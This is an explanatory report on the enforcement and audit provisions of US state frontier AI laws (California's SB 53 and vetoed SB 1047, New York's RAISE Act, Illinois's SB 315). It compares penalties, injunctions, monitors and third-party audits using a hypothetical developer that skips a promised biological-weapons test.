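# Enforcement and audit provisions in US state frontier AI laws

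## The laws, the enforcers and the kinds of outside scrutiny

State frontier AI laws regulate the companies that train the most powerful artificial intelligence models. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since September 2025. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's client alert, concludes that the three laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in effect means every major developer in the world. The core duty in all three states is to write down how the company will keep its models from causing a catastrophe, publish the document, and follow it.

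California relies on its attorney general to enforce its frontier AI law by suing for penalties. New York does too, and adds a dedicated office inside its financial regulator. Illinois adds a yearly audit by an outside firm. None of the three states places a person inside the company who answers to the state. Courts and regulators have installed independent monitors at companies in other industries, but whether a state could do so at an AI developer is an open legal question.

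### Which models and companies the laws cover

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on broad data, has general output and can be used for many kinds of task. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. Crowell & Moring reported in July 2026 that only a handful of models exceeded that figure, and that analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Under the law, a company that trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers have the heavier duties.

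One of those duties is to publish a frontier AI framework, which the California Legislature defined as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks." A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

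The framework has to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer treats a capability as dangerous and the safeguards it then applies. The developer largely chooses which tests to run and when. This affects enforcement, because a breach is easier to detect when the developer names its tests than when it describes its approach in general terms.

Illinois and New York adopted these definitions almost word for word. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* have the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law. New York, however, requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", a phrase that California's law lacks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains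 that the earlier version of the New York act used computing instead of revenue to classify developers.

### The laws in order of date

- 29 September 2024: California's governor, Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, rejected the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which would have made developers hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026 according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).
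- December 2025: New York enacted the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, with effect from 1 January 2027, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report.
- 6 July 2026: Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.
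- 9 September 2026: Newsom signed SB 813, on organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, on a state registry of AI auditors, as reported in Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

As of early December 2026, SB 53 is the only one of the three frontier acts that binds anyone yet. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, included a yearly audit. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the audit among the provisions that legislators left out of SB 53 in 2025. Illinois revived it in 2026.

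New York's two signing dates result from a local custom called the chapter amendment. The governor signs a bill after agreeing with the legislature on changes, and the legislature then passes those changes as a second bill. Older accounts of the RAISE Act therefore give outdated penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendment cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million before the law took effect.

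### Attorneys general and the remedies they seek

A state attorney general is the state's chief lawyer. Voters elect the attorney general in California, New York and Illinois, so the governor does not choose who holds the office, and the two may be political rivals. The office represents the state in court, investigates companies and sues those it believes have broken the law. It often demands documents and testimony before suing. Under all three frontier acts, the attorney general brings the suit for breach of a framework and private citizens cannot, so nobody collects that penalty if the attorney general decides not to sue.

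A civil penalty is money a company pays the state for breaking a law, without a criminal conviction. A court normally sets the amount, up to a maximum in the statute, but agencies can impose some penalties themselves. For example, after a hearing, New York's new office may charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file a required disclosure statement. A penalty applies to past conduct and does not require the company to change what it does, though the company may change to avoid another penalty.

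An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A company that disobeys is in contempt of court, and a judge can impose fines that mount until it complies. Judges can issue a preliminary injunction while a case is still running and a permanent one at the end. Injunctions are a form of equitable relief, which covers court remedies other than damages and penalties. Other forms include orders to give up profits and the appointment of a monitor or a receiver (a person who takes control of a company's property on the court's behalf).

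The penalty sections of the three frontier acts authorize monetary penalties and do not mention injunctions. SB 53 allows injunctions elsewhere, but only for employees who face retaliation for reporting dangers. All three acts preserve remedies under other laws. An attorney general who wants a monitor would therefore have to find the authority in an older, general law or persuade the company to accept a monitor.

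Companies often agree to settle enforcement cases. How useful a settlement is to the state depends a good deal on its legal form. In a consent judgment (also called a consent decree), the two sides negotiate terms and a judge enters them as a court order. Breaking those terms is contempt of court, just as it is with an injunction the state won at trial.

A consent order, as used here, is a settlement between a company and an agency, such as New York's Department of Financial Services. It is binding without a court's involvement, and the agency enforces it with the powers it already has over the company. For a bank, those include power over its licence to operate, which gives the bank a strong reason to comply.

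An assurance of discontinuance is a tool of the New York attorney general, although some other states have similar ones. The company promises in writing to stop a practice, and often to do more, and the attorney general accepts the promise instead of suing. Because no judge has ordered anything, breaking the promise is not contempt, and the attorney general must then go to court. But under New York's Executive Law, proof that the company broke the assurance counts as proof that it broke the underlying law, unless the company can rebut it.

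### Audits, evaluations, examinations and monitors

People use the word "audit" loosely for almost any outside look at an AI company. Four practices need separate names.

In a third-party audit, an outside firm hired by the developer periodically checks whether the developer complies with the law and with its own framework. The auditor examines the company's records, its controls and who had authority to make which decisions. A model evaluation tests the model itself. An evaluator might try to get the model to plan a cyberattack or help with a dangerous pathogen, then measure how far it gets and whether the safeguards stop it. A company can pass either check and fail the other. For example, it may follow its published procedures and still release a dangerous model.

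Even specialists blur the line between auditing a developer's compliance and assessing its models. Crowell & Moring describe the Illinois audits as "examining model risks and mitigations", but the act has the auditor report on whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework section, where it deviated, and how good its internal controls are. None of this requires the auditor to test a model. California's two new laws cover both practices. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, presents SB 813 as a voluntary framework for assessing AI systems and models. Xinhua reports that a "covered AI audit" under the two laws assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

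In an examination, a government supervisor's own employees inspect a company's books, systems and staff. Supervisors routinely examine banks and insurers. An independent monitor is an outside person or firm appointed under a court order, settlement or agency order to watch one company's compliance, and report on it, for a fixed time.

Illinois is the only state that requires yearly audits of frontier developers, so the audit column here is based on its act. The other columns describe usual practice, though particular contracts and orders differ.

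| | Third-party audit | Model evaluation | Examination | Independent monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the outsider? | The developer, within rules on independence and competence | Usually the developer | The supervisor, which sends its own staff | The court or agency, or both sides jointly, often from candidates the company proposes |
| What triggers the work? | The calendar: once a year | A planned release, or a threshold in the framework | A schedule, or the supervisor's own concern | A violation, alleged or proven |
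| Who pays? | The developer | Usually the developer | The supervisor, which often recovers the cost from the companies it oversees | The company |
| Who receives the report? | The developer, which then publishes a redacted copy and sends one to the state | The developer, which publishes a summary | The supervisor, usually in confidence, and the company | The court, attorney general or agency, and usually the company |
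| What follows from a bad finding? | Recommendations, and possibly a suit over the underlying breach | Whatever the framework provides, such as more safeguards or a delay | An order to correct the problem, or penalties | A return to the court or agency, which can punish the company or extend the monitor's term |

The Illinois rules limit the auditor's conflicts of interest. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the developer still picks the auditor and reads the report first. It then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Failing to have an audit done is an offence under the act, but receiving a bad report is not. The attorney general would have to sue over the breach that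 the auditor found, and prove it.

When a monitor starts work, the state already has a case against the company or has settled one, and the monitor reports to someone with the power to act on the findings. But monitors normally arrive late, only after something has gone wrong and a court or agency has taken it up.

### The skipped-test example

To compare the laws, this section uses an invented company with its headquarters in San Francisco and offices in New York and Chicago. It had revenue of $5 billion in 2027 and has trained a new model using 5 × 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of $300 million. The cost is relevant only to SB 1047, which set its threshold partly by cost. In its published framework, the company plainly promises that before releasing any new frontier model, it will test whether the model can give expert-level help in making a biological weapon, and that a senior safety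 committee will review the result.

On 1 March 2028 the company releases the model to customers in all three states. Managers go ahead knowing that the company has not run the test, which would have delayed the launch by three weeks, and that the committee has reviewed nothing. The company publishes a transparency report the same day, as the laws require for each new frontier model. The report describes the tests that staff did run and leaves out the one they skipped. Every sentence in it is true, but a reader could easily take the list to be complete. Nobody is hurt and nobody misuses the model. No one knows whether the model would have passed the test. The company has no earlier violations.

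Illinois does not require developers to publish and follow a framework until 1 January 2028. A developer that fails to follow its framework is already in breach in California, and will be in New York from January 2027. All three acts make a large frontier developer liable to a civil penalty for failing to comply with its own framework, whether or not the failure causes injury.

The company does not, however, have to report the skipped test as a critical safety incident, because that term covers only four events: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The state would have to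 learn of the skipped test from an employee, an auditor, or a reader who compared the framework with the transparency report and noticed the gap.

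## The annual audit in California's vetoed SB 1047

In late August 2024, both houses of the California Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required a yearly audit by an outside auditor who might have caught a skipped test. The version sent to the governor, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), would also have let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction, a power missing from the penalty sections of all three later acts.

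### Who needed an auditor, and what the auditor checked

The audit duty applied to the developer of any "covered model". Until 2027, that meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also meant a model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency was to update the operation thresholds every year. The bill had no revenue test, so a start-up that spent enough on a single training run would have had the same audit duty as the largest technology companies.

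SB 1047 would have required the auditor, from 1 January 2026, to check compliance with section 22603, which contained nearly all of a developer's safety duties. Before training began, the developer had to have cybersecurity to protect the model, the ability to shut it down completely, and a written "safety and security protocol", the forerunner of what later laws call a frontier AI framework. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them and take reasonable care to implement safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

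DLA Piper (2026) explains that Illinois's auditors will check compliance only with the law's section on frameworks. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had a broader job, which included deciding whether the company took reasonable care and whether a model on the market was unreasonably risky. The bill did not tell auditors to test models themselves, but they probably could not have judged risk without studying the developer's test results closely. Their work would have been made easier by the requirement that the protocol state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them.

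The bill would have required the developer to show the auditor any unredacted material the audit required. The auditor would then have had to write a report that assessed the developer's steps to comply in detail, identified any breaches, and recommended improvements. The report would also have assessed the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had the power to enforce it. The lead auditor would have signed the report to certify the results.

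The bill would have required the developer to keep the full audit report for as long as the model remained available, plus five years. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted copy and send the same copy to the attorney general. It could redact only what it reasonably needed to withhold to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The attorney general could demand the full version, but the public could not obtain it through a records request. The bill set no deadline for publication.

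The bill also set few limits on who could serve as an auditor. The audit had to be independent and follow "best practices for auditors", but the bill did not bar auditors from owning shares in the developer or earning a bonus for a clean report. The Government Operations Agency was to issue binding rules on auditors' integrity and independence, consistent at a minimum with federal guidance. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve those rules. It included one seat for the AI industry, one for the open-source community, and others for experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity. The agency's deadline was 1 January 2027, a year after the audit duty was to begin, so the first audits might have gone ahead without any binding standard.

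Auditors would also have faced penalties. The bill barred them from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report, and the attorney general could have sued those who broke the audit provisions intentionally or recklessly. The maximums were apparently $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for each later one and $10 million in total for related violations, but careless drafting leaves some doubt. The penalty clause ties the $50,000 figure to a section on operators of computing clusters, and it singles out the paragraph on publishing reports, although the ban on false statements is in the next one. Another wrong cross-reference directs auditors to the agency's rules on computing thresholds instead of its rules on audits. A court could probably have worked around all three errors. For example, an auditor who knowingly lied would have acted intentionally, and so would have been liable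 under the general wording.

### Penalties, injunctions and other relief

The attorney general could sue over any violation of the California Legislature's bill, but the large penalties depended on harm or danger. The violation had to cause death, bodily harm, damage to property or theft, or else constitute "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". A court could then impose up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for a later one. For a training run that cost $100 million, the maximums were:

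- first violation: 10% × $100 million = $10 million
- each later violation: 30% × $100 million = $30 million

The calculation used average market prices for cloud computing at the time of training, so a developer could not lower its maximum penalty by training cheaply on its own machines. The maximum rose with training cost, whereas SB 53's stays at $1 million per violation. It did not rise with the harm caused, which the bill addressed separately by letting the attorney general recover damages, including punitive damages. The bill also voided contract terms that shifted liability to customers, and it let courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to escape liability.

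If a developer had skipped part of its protocol and nothing dangerous followed, no civil penalty would have applied. The attorney general could still have asked for an injunction or a declaratory judgment, which settles what the law requires of someone without ordering them to do it. The harm condition did not apply to these remedies, so the state could have gone to court before anyone was hurt.

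SB 1047's list of remedies ended with "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". An attorney general who wanted an independent monitor inside a developer could have relied on those words and on the power to seek an injunction. The bill did not mention monitors, and a judge might have refused. But the request could have been based on the frontier AI statute itself, which is not possible under SB 53.

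### The skipped test under SB 1047

If Newsom had signed the bill and the agency had left the threshold at 10^26 operations, the company's $300 million model would be a covered model, and the company's protocol would include the promises of a biological weapons test and a committee review. Releasing the model without either would breach the company's duty to ensure that staff carry out the protocol as written. The company would probably also have failed to assess the model properly, since the bill lists biological weapons among its critical harms and staff tested only for other dangers.

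An auditor would very likely find this, because the protocol names the test, the company must keep records of its tests, and there is no record of this one. The auditor could spot the gap without expertise in biology or an opinion about how dangerous the model is. The weak point is timing, because the company releases the model on 1 March 2028, and if its last audit finished in February, the next might not start until early 2029.

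A different provision would have applied sooner. Within 30 days of the release, the company had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement had to give the outcome of the risk assessment and describe the testing behind it. By 31 March 2028, that officer would have had to disclose the gap or sign a misleading statement. In this example, the audit matters mainly by making a misleading statement riskier, because an auditor would later check the company's records.

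The company might also have had to report a safety incident within 72 hours. The bill's definition of an incident included a critical failure of administrative controls, which is a fair description of managers bypassing a safety committee. But the failure had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, which would have been hard to show without the test result.

The company might not have paid a penalty. The maximum was $30 million, 10% of the training cost, but to collect any of it, the attorney general would have had to show that the release was an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The state could argue that selling a model without knowing whether it can help make a biological weapon is itself a threat. The company would answer that this uncertainty is not an imminent risk, and it would probably have the better argument unless someone tested the model and it failed.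 SB 53, the enacted law, requires no such proof, so its smaller penalty would be easier to collect on these facts.

An injunction suits the case better because a judge could have ordered the company to run the three-week test, give its committee the result, and suspend access to the model in the meantime.

### What Newsom objected to

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied "stringent standards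 to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted regulation based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

Newsom did not mention audits in his veto message. He noted that the bill would create the Board of Frontier Models, which would have approved the audit rules, but he did not criticize the board. He endorsed much of what an audit is for: "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote, and "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable." The veto is therefore poor evidence that he opposed audits. A reader could infer that he thought it was too early for any binding standards, including audit standards, but he did not write that.

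Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied in a statement that AI companies' voluntary promises are unenforceable and seldom serve the public well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered the veto message line by line in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. He wrote that the bill's safeguards mostly required developers to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. This reasonably answers the complaint about stringent standards, since developers would have written most of the standards themselves. It does not cover the duty of reasonable care or the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, which the legislature wrote.

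### The case for audits and the case against

The fullest public argument about audits came a year later, over SB 53. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had set up the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Its final report, in June 2025, called third-party risk assessment essential. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July, used that report to argue for annual audits.

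The committee's main argument was that developers should not evaluate themselves. An audit only partly solves this, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The working group valued third-party evaluators because there are thousands of them, they come from varied backgrounds, and they have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. It classified contractors separately, as second parties. A firm that a developer hires to check its compliance looks more like a contractor, so the report supports outside scrutiny in general more strongly than it supports this kind of audit.

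The committee also drew on the working group's account of the energy industry, whose internal research had predicted climate damage. It suggested that independent audits could have changed the course of the climate crisis. The comparison works for audits that make a company's private findings public. A compliance auditor with full access might well read such findings, but would have to report them only if they were relevant to compliance. The working group also argued that if outsiders verify safety practices and the results are public, companies that cut corners stand out and their competitors have a reason to do better. That argument fits compliance audits better than the energy industry comparison does.

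The most developed objection was that there were too few qualified auditors. People who commented on the working group's draft in March 2025 said that the field was immature, that it lacked evaluation standards and measurement science, and that evaluators had trouble getting access to models. The committee replied that a legal requirement would help create the market, and it proposed waiting until 2030 to give auditing firms time to grow. A statute can also solve the access problem by ordering developers to open their records, but it cannot make measurement science develop on a schedule. The lack of measurement science matters much more for deciding whether a model is unreasonably dangerous, as SB 1047 would have required, than for checking whether a company ran a test it had promised to run.

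MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) reports that critics of a similar proposal in New York questioned its cost and effectiveness. On cost, the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the bill covered only companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more on training, and required little beyond what they already did voluntarily. It was defending the bill before the committee added audits. Effectiveness is harder to argue either way, since no state has yet put a frontier developer through a mandatory audit.

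On detailed protocols, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups argued that a developer should not have to stick with a safety technique just because it is in a published document, if a better one is available. The same concern applies to audits, because an auditor who checks conduct against the text could record the improvement as a breach. The July draft of SB 53 reduced this risk by having auditors report only "substantial" noncompliance and by letting a developer change its protocol if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

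### How SB 53 and the RAISE Act lost their audits

SB 53 had no audit requirement when it reached the committee in July 2025. Wiener agreed to add annual independent audits, starting on 1 January 2030. The auditor would report whether the developer had substantially complied with its protocol and where the protocol was too unclear to tell, which could expose developers that kept their commitments vague. The auditor would also need at least one person with expertise in corporate compliance and one with technical expertise in the safety of foundation models.

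Under this draft, the auditor rather than the developer would have sent the attorney general a fair summary of the outcome within 30 days of finishing the audit. In other respects the draft was weaker than SB 1047. It did not require the developer to publish the audit report or expressly give the attorney general a right to the full version. The public would have seen only anonymized, combined information in an annual state report. The maximum penalty for an auditor was $10,000.

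The committee added the audit partly because of a mistake. Its analysis described third-party audits as arguably the most significant difference between SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which had just passed. The RAISE Act as introduced in March 2025 required developers to hire auditors and submit annual reports to the attorney general, but amendments removed that duty before the June vote, as MultiState reported at the time. The California committee had cited version A, an earlier print of the bill. Hochul signed version B, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).

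California's audit requirement lasted less than two months. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a floor analysis, does not list it among the provisions of the 2 September text. In a second analysis, for a hearing on 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the omission of audits first among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The list also included a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

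The committee did not identify who had objected to audits, or why. The opposition letters it had summarized in July were responses to a text without an audit requirement. Wiener told the September hearing that the amendments followed intensive work with stakeholders "including the administration", according to a CalMatters transcript. The governor's staff therefore took part in the negotiations, though Wiener's remark does not show that they asked for this change. The Assembly passed the narrower bill by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

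In May 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes revived the idea of an annual audit in New York with the State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which would amend the RAISE Act he had sponsored. Each year, a third-party verifier would check whether the developer had complied with the framework, whether its redactions were lawful, and whether its statements to the public and the state matched the verifier's findings. The verifier would publish a summary, and the state could inspect the full report. Developers could not make payment depend on the result. Until 2029 they could hire any firm with no financial ties to them. After that they would have to choose a firm accredited by the state's new AI office, which could bar a verifier's staff from working for frontier developers for a period after leaving the verifier.

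## Illinois's audit requirement and California's rules for auditors

Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to undergo the kind of yearly audit that California's legislators had dropped. It is the first state law to do so, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Two months after Illinois acted, California passed rules for AI auditors but did not require any developer to hire one.

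### When the Illinois audit starts and what it covers

The Illinois General Assembly required large frontier developers to "annually retain" an outside auditor from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A company whose revenue first passed $500 million during 2027 would qualify on 1 January 2028, so its duty to retain an auditor would begin on 31 March. The act sets no deadline for completing an audit and does not define the period each audit covers. The duty to publish and follow a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who started that month would have very little conduct to check against the framework.

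The audit covers compliance with section 10 of the act. Besides the framework, that section requires transparency reports on new models and summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its own models, normally every three months. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. The audit doesn't cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which are in other sections. However, a framework has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so the auditor would still see part of that work.

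Unlike SB 1047, section 10 contains no duty of reasonable care and no ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model. The auditor therefore mainly checks whether the developer kept its own promises. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocate who helped shape the bill, acknowledged this limit in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). He wants the next step to be outside judgments on whether models are ready for release.

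The auditor must state in the report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10, describe any material deviations, explain the reasons for them and recommend improvements. An auditor could find substantial compliance overall and still report a serious deviation. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has given the senior staff in charge of compliance enough authority to do the job. The report must describe the audit's methods and list the people who worked on the audit, with any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

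### Independence and access

The act bars the developer and auditor from having a "financial interest" in each other but does not define the term. It also has no express rule against auditors checking their own work, so a consultancy that helped write a framework could perhaps audit compliance with it. The act does not limit how many years a firm can keep the same client, or stop a lead auditor from taking a job with the developer a month after signing the report. The requirement to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" may fill some of these gaps, because accountants' standards include rules on independence.

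No state agency approves the auditor. The auditing firm must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the act. The developer can impose security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on its premises, banning notes and copies, and requiring confidentiality. Some of this is sensible, since thieves might target records of how a model performed in weapons tests. But auditors who cannot take notes will struggle to show how they reached their findings. The penalty section does not list obstruction as a separate offence, but if a developer withheld so much that the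 audit became meaningless, the attorney general could argue that it had not had the required audit.

### What follows if the auditor finds a breach

The developer has 30 days to publish a copy of the report. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The emergency management agency and the attorney general can request access to the report, but only "with redactions". If officials do obtain an unredacted report, the act exempts it from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation.

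A finding of noncompliance does not require the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations, fix its procedures or withdraw a model. The attorney general can sue over the underlying breach, and a court can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The same maximums apply to a developer that fails to get an audit. They also apply to misleading statements about compliance, which should discourage developers from publishing a misleading summary of an unfavorable audit report.

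The act does not authorize injunctions, so a court could order a company to run a missing safety test only under other law. The emergency management agency can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day, but only over a separate disclosure statement identifying the company, its owners and its contacts.

Developers could choose to follow a future federal law instead of the Illinois requirements once the state agency designated that law as a substitute. The agency could do so only if the federal law required independent audits at least roughly as strict as those Illinois requires.

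| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit? | Developers of models above computing and cost thresholds | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| When does the duty begin? | 2026 | 2028 |
| What does the auditor check? | Nearly all safety duties, including reasonable care | The framework, transparency reports and related duties |
| Who sets the independence rules? | A state agency | The act itself |
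| Can the attorney general demand the full report? | Yes | The act gives no such right |
| Can the state penalize the auditor? | Yes, for intentional or reckless breaches | Not under the act |
| Can the attorney general seek an injunction? | Yes | Not under the act |

### California's registry and its verification organizations

California's two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, regulate auditors rather than developers. Both use the term "covered AI audit" for an audit of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier draft, shown in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the auditor assess whether the system or model met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Legislators replaced that wording, so a covered audit, like Illinois's audit, mainly checks how a company runs its procedures.

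The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. To register, a firm pays a fee and supplies a description of its services, any certifications it holds, the California laws under which it audits, and its operating procedure, including the standards it applies. It does not have to pass an examination, but it must assign people who together have the skills for each audit.

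AB 1405 has stricter independence rules than the Illinois act. A registered auditor:

- may not have any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence;
- may not evaluate a system or control that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client;
- may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

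Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the client while working on the audit. An earlier version would have barred them from joining the client for 12 months afterwards, but the final law lets them join it as soon as their work ends. Licensed accountants satisfy these independence rules by following their profession's standards.

Under AB 1405, the auditor gives the report to the client and must keep it for at least ten years. No one has to publish it or send it to the state. The report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received, a useful requirement that the Illinois act does not state explicitly. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to correct the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general.

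SB 813 adds a more selective status, "independent verification organization", for AI auditors that the agency designates because they have demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish designation criteria that take account of technical staff, conflicts of interest and freedom from the assessed company's control. It must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These organizations may charge market rates, but not fees that depend on the outcome.

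A frontier developer can comply with California's AB 1405, SB 813 and SB 53 without hiring an auditor. AB 1405 applies once someone has decided to buy an audit. SB 813 expressly does not require any company to hire a verification organization or undergo a covered audit. SB 53, which imposes the framework duty, has no audit requirement.

Volunteering for an audit gives developers little legal protection. An early version of SB 813 would have given developers of certified models a defence in lawsuits over injuries and property damage, and a later version would have had courts presume that they had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit performed to a recognized standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence in such a lawsuit.

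The California registry might still affect Illinois audits. An Illinois audit of whether a San Francisco company follows its framework will examine many of the controls that SB 53 requires, so it could count as a covered AI audit from 2029. But "state law" in AB 1405 probably means California law, and the statute also exempts audits required by other laws that became operative before its own "effective dates". Illinois's requirement starts in 2028, after AB 1405 becomes law but before the registration duty begins, so it is unclear whether the exemption applies.

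Two other states have taken smaller steps, neither of which requires developers to undergo an audit. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) creates a pilot programme, from July 2027 to June 2030, in which the state may approve up to five independent verification organizations. These organizations will assess the AI models themselves against levels of acceptable risk that each organization proposes and the state reviews. Developers can use a favourable result as evidence in some private injury cases, but neither side can use it in an enforcement action by the attorney general or a state agency. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) only orders a study of whether to create a similar framework, with a report due by 1 November 2026.

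### The skipped test under the Illinois act

The hypothetical company would have to hire an auditor at some point in 2028. As under SB 1047, the auditor would very likely discover that the test and the committee review never took place, because the framework plainly commits the company to both.

The timing depends largely on the company. If it hired an auditor in January 2028 to review its conduct up to the end of February, the audit would not cover the 1 March release, and the next audit might not start until 2029. If it hired an auditor in October 2028 and received the report in mid-January 2029, the company would have until mid-February to publish. By then customers would have been using the model for more than eleven months.

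The company would learn of the finding first. The public, the emergency management agency and the attorney general would normally learn of it when the company published the redacted report. The company could probably redact details of how the biological test works on public safety grounds, but it would struggle to justify redacting the fact that staff never ran the test. The auditor has no duty to warn the state earlier, and a confidentiality agreement might forbid it. A safety tester could report the violation much sooner, in the week of the release, because the act protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general.

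For a single first violation, the maximum penalty of $1 million would be 0.02% of the company's $5 billion revenue. The act would not let the attorney general ask a court to make the company run the test or suspend the model. Publication of the report could hurt the company more than the penalty, since customers and the attorneys general of California and New York would read it. If the company uses one framework in all three states, an audit for Illinois could prompt a lawsuit in each. A voluntary audit under California's rules might find the same facts, but no one would have to disclose them outside the company.

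### The dispute over standards, auditors and independence

Technology trade groups argued that nobody could yet properly perform the audit Illinois was demanding. In its letter *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), NetChoice asked Pritzker to veto the whole bill or, failing that, the audit clause alone. NetChoice wrote in a summary of the letter that the necessary standards, certifying bodies and compliance methods "simply do not exist". The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) also raised practical concerns about the audits. According to Dougherty, TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told legislators that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications.

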